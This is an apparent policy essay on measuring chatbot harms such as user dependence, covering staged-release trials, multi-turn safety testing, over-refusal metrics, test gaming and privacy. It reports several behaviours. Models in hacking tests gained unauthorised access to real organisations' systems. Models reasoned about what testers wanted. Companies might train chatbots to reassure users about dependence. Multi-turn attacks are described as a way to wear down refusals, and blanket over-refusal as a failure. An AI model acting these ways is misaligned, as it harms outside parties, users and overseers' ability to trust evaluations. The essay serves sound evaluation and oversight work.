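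Users can report how they feel, though they may not recognise or admit it, and the company has records of when and how long they talk to the chatbot. The records can show that somebody opens it at three in the morning, but not whether he is dependent on it or works nights. Researchers therefore need to link the records to users' answers, which requires the users' consent and the company's cooperation. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, participants explicitly consented to the analysis of their individual data and received $100 each.

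The choice of whom to survey also matters. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found signs of emotional dependence among young adults, very few of whom used chatbots for companionship. A survey of companion app users would have missed most of them.

The hardest part is finding a comparison group. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that 22 of 149 people (about one in seven) reported at least one of five symptoms of dependence at the end of the study. The researchers had encouraged 89 of them to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes, while the other 60 carried on as usual. Symptoms appeared in 13 of the 89 (14.6 per cent) and 9 of the 60 (15 per cent), so the encouragement made no visible difference to this figure.

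This doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because the second group could use AI too. The OpenAI–MIT trial has a similar limitation, since it mainly compares voice with text and personal conversations with other tasks. Such comparisons can help a company choose a safer design, but to estimate how much dependence a product causes, researchers need people who go without it for a while. A company could provide this comparison group by giving a new companion feature to a random half of volunteers six months before the rest.

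The indicator would then be the share of people with the feature who meet the definition after six months, minus the share among those still waiting. If the shares were 15 and 10 per cent, the indicator would be 5 percentage points. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 680 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. At $100 a person, payments to participants would total about $136,000. Detecting a difference of one point, between 11 and 10 per cent, would take about 14,700 people in each group and $2.9 million in payments.

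Staff and analysis would add to this, but even the larger sum is about 0.6 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California's heavier duties apply. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for a large developer, although it could be a good one for a small company or a university. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* announces $5 million in grants for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. That would pay for one of the larger studies with money left over, but it lets a company whose product is under study choose which researchers to fund.

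The number would still be an incomplete measure. The most dependent users might drop out of the study, and volunteers may differ from other users. If the study admitted only adults, it would provide no data on children. It also would not measure the effect on friends and relatives who see less of a dependent person, or show whether the dependence did lasting damage. Even so, a company that found a difference of 5 points would have a reason to change the feature, and a regulator could ask about the result.

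### Testing a whole conversation

A developer can test before release whether its chatbot's replies encourage dependence, for instance by having another model play a lonely user. Anthropic's guidance for such tests recommends involving clinicians, checking automatic grades against human experts, and using at least 100 distinct cases for complex conversations or 1,000 for simpler single exchanges. These tests are cheaper than following thousands of people, but simulated users do not become dependent, so a company would still need the survey to find out whether good replies in the test were associated with less dependence among real users.

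Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives broader advice on testing whether a model's answers cause or contribute to harm. One of its main criticisms is of tests that send a model a single question. Business Standard describes an example from the paper in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks innocent, but the conversation as a whole shows that the user is preparing a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to each answer, and failing the whole conversation if any of the tested model's replies is inappropriate.

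Simple arithmetic shows why length matters. If a model gives a harmful reply to 2 per cent of messages, and each message is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in a ten-message conversation is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18 per cent

A user who adapts to each refusal could get further than one who asks a single question. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 leading models and found that single-question results differed enough from those of longer attacks to rank models in the wrong order.

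Anthropic also warns against judging a model by how often it refuses. As Ryan explains in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a model that refused every question about suicide would score well on such a test but fail people in a crisis. The paper therefore recommends measuring needless refusals as well as harmful answers. It also recommends that developers check AI graders against human judgment, because a grader may pass a dangerous answer that includes a warning.

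A developer can make most of these improvements without anyone's permission, but they improve the measurement of a risk that developers already test for. A company could follow all of Anthropic's advice on harmful answers and never check whether its users were becoming dependent.

### Measures that constrain one another

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco expect even good tests to become less reliable over time. They think Goodhart's law is especially severe in AI because a model can adapt to a test during training without anyone planning it. They first suggest using several measures that are in tension with one another. In automated hiring, for example, one measure checks whether the system picks suitable candidates, another whether it selects from different groups at equal rates, and a third whether it works as well on applicants from other settings.

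Anthropic measures needless refusals alongside harmful answers, so a model cannot do well on both by refusing everything. The dependence indicator would also need a second measure, because a company could lower dependence by making the chatbot cold and useless. A regulator should therefore also ask whether people in distress got the help they wanted.

Gasser and colleagues object to combining such measures into one score because it hides the trade-off between them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Suppose one model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and answers 61 per cent of harmless ones, and another manages 80 per cent on each. Both average 80, but a hospital and a bank might reasonably choose different models. A regulator can avoid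 this problem by publishing the parts separately and setting a minimum for each.

This is the easiest of the proposals to carry out. When both measures come from tests of the model, the developer can run them together at little extra cost. Taking both measures costs much more when one requires following real people, and a developer has little reason to pay for that unless a law or its customers require it.

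### Reviewing and retiring tests

The second proposal is to keep reviewing whether each measure still tracks what it is meant to. Gasser and colleagues suggest looking for sudden jumps to near-perfect scores, strong models whose scores have become almost identical, test questions that have leaked into training data, and test gains that do not appear in real use.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how the company's own models behave in tests with how they behave in real use. To OpenAI's surprise, models that often reasoned about what testers wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in tests still tended to do better in real use.

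A test like this can be good enough for ranking models and still be a poor basis for a legal threshold. Suppose model A respects warnings 80 per cent of the time in the test and 90 per cent in use, while model B manages 70 and 85. The test ranks them correctly, but a rule requiring 85 per cent in the test would reject both, although both reach that level in use. With another generation of models, the test could instead overstate performance in use, and the rule would then approve models it should reject.

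Only the company has the records needed for this comparison, so an outside reviewer must either get access to them or take the company's word. Gasser and colleagues want several evaluators with different incentives, and they cite the Hubble Space Telescope as a warning. Its flawed mirror passed ground tests because the testing instruments were wrongly calibrated, and nobody had made an effective independent check. They admit that no AI governance institution can do this work yet. The common fund for auditors that some Californian reformers want could pay for it if the law also gave reviewers access to the records.

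Their third proposal is an expiry date for every major set of tests, after which the tests lapse unless someone shows that they still work. A legislature could write this into law in one sentence, but somebody would have to pay for new tests every few years. The legislature would also have to decide what happens when a test expires without a replacement, because any company duty that depends on the test would disappear too. The law could prevent this by requiring an outside review until a new test is ready.

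Replacing a test makes it harder to tell whether models have become safer or the new questions are easier. To check, evaluators can run both the old and new tests for one round, at roughly twice the usual expense. Tests with expiry dates still need regular review, because a test set to expire after three years may be useless after six months.

### Gaming and privacy

Companies could game new indicators as well. To lower its dependence figure, a developer might survey users just after a pleasant conversation, or train its chatbot to assure them that they are not dependent. An outside body could make this harder by choosing whom to survey and when. If regulators responded to a bad figure with an investigation instead of an automatic fine, companies would gain less by cheating, but they would also have less reason to improve.

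*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks its Claude models to judge the safety of each conversation straight after replying. On one model, the method caught 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. Since June, it has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. It needs only a short instruction and a few words of output, so the company can afford to use it on every conversation. Privacy is a harder problem, because the most informative records are often the most intimate.

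When harmful conversations are rare, even a 1 per cent error rate can mean that most flagged conversations are harmless. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, then out of a million the method would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag 9,990, or about 13 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Anthropic gives each flagged conversation a priority for human review, which should reduce the number that people read. But a similar search for dependence would flag people for being lonely or grieving, and many of them would object to a stranger reading what they had written.

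Some purposes don't require anyone to read individual conversations. A company can publish totals, or let researchers analyse records without names. Rao and colleagues report that this only partly protects people, because times and details may still identify them, and the more a company blurs the data, the less anyone can learn from it. The dependence study avoids most of this difficulty by using volunteers, but this makes its sample less representative. Privacy is therefore a better argument against monitoring every user than against measuring dependence at all.

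### Evidence that needs no score

Regulators can also learn from incidents and records without deciding beforehand what to count. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic responded by searching the existing records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, which none of the tests had been designed to detect.

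Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, which the company noticed only in August, while gathering records to share with the evaluator METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found the same four incidents.

An outside researcher with direct access to the company's records could also look for patterns that the company had never thought of. But access is hard to arrange. According to Rao and colleagues, privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing records, and the company that makes a model may not know how another firm uses it in a product. Companies also gain little by reporting their own failures. They are unlikely to give independent researchers regular access unless a law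 requires it, and the law would have to specify who may see which records.

Incident reports would be little help in measuring dependence on chatbots, because people who spend too many evenings talking to a chatbot might never file one. Researchers could find these people by surveying a sample of users over time.

### Late harms and missing rows

A survey may come too late if the harm takes years to appear. For example, researchers could not show that a childhood spent with chatbots makes adults worse at friendship until the children had grown up. Early signs, such as failed attempts to cut down on use, can give some warning, and a staged release lets a company stop before everyone has the feature. The company would have to decide in advance what result would make it stop, because a popular feature is hard to withdraw.

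This reply is much weaker for the concentration of power. Nobody can withhold AI from half of a country's economy as a comparison, the way a company can delay a feature for half its volunteers. Comparing countries that adopt AI at different speeds might help, but they also trade with one another and differ in many other ways. An indicator such as workers' share of national income could show a change without showing that AI caused it, and perhaps only after workers had lost much of their influence. The middle position is therefore strongest for harms to individual users and weakest for the slow changes in society that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

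A longer list of indicators can also mislead people into thinking it covers everything. A minister who sees twenty good results may not ask about a risk that none of them measures, much as BP's managers did not ask about their pipes. Only about a third of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed were explicit about the limits of their coverage. They recommend that every benchmark state which risks it leaves out and what it assumes about how people will use the model.

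A regulator could do the same with its own list by keeping a row for each serious risk and writing "not measured" where it has no indicator. This would cost almost nothing. But it wouldn't oblige anyone to measure those risks, so the law would also have to name someone responsible for trying, and give them a budget and a reporting deadline.
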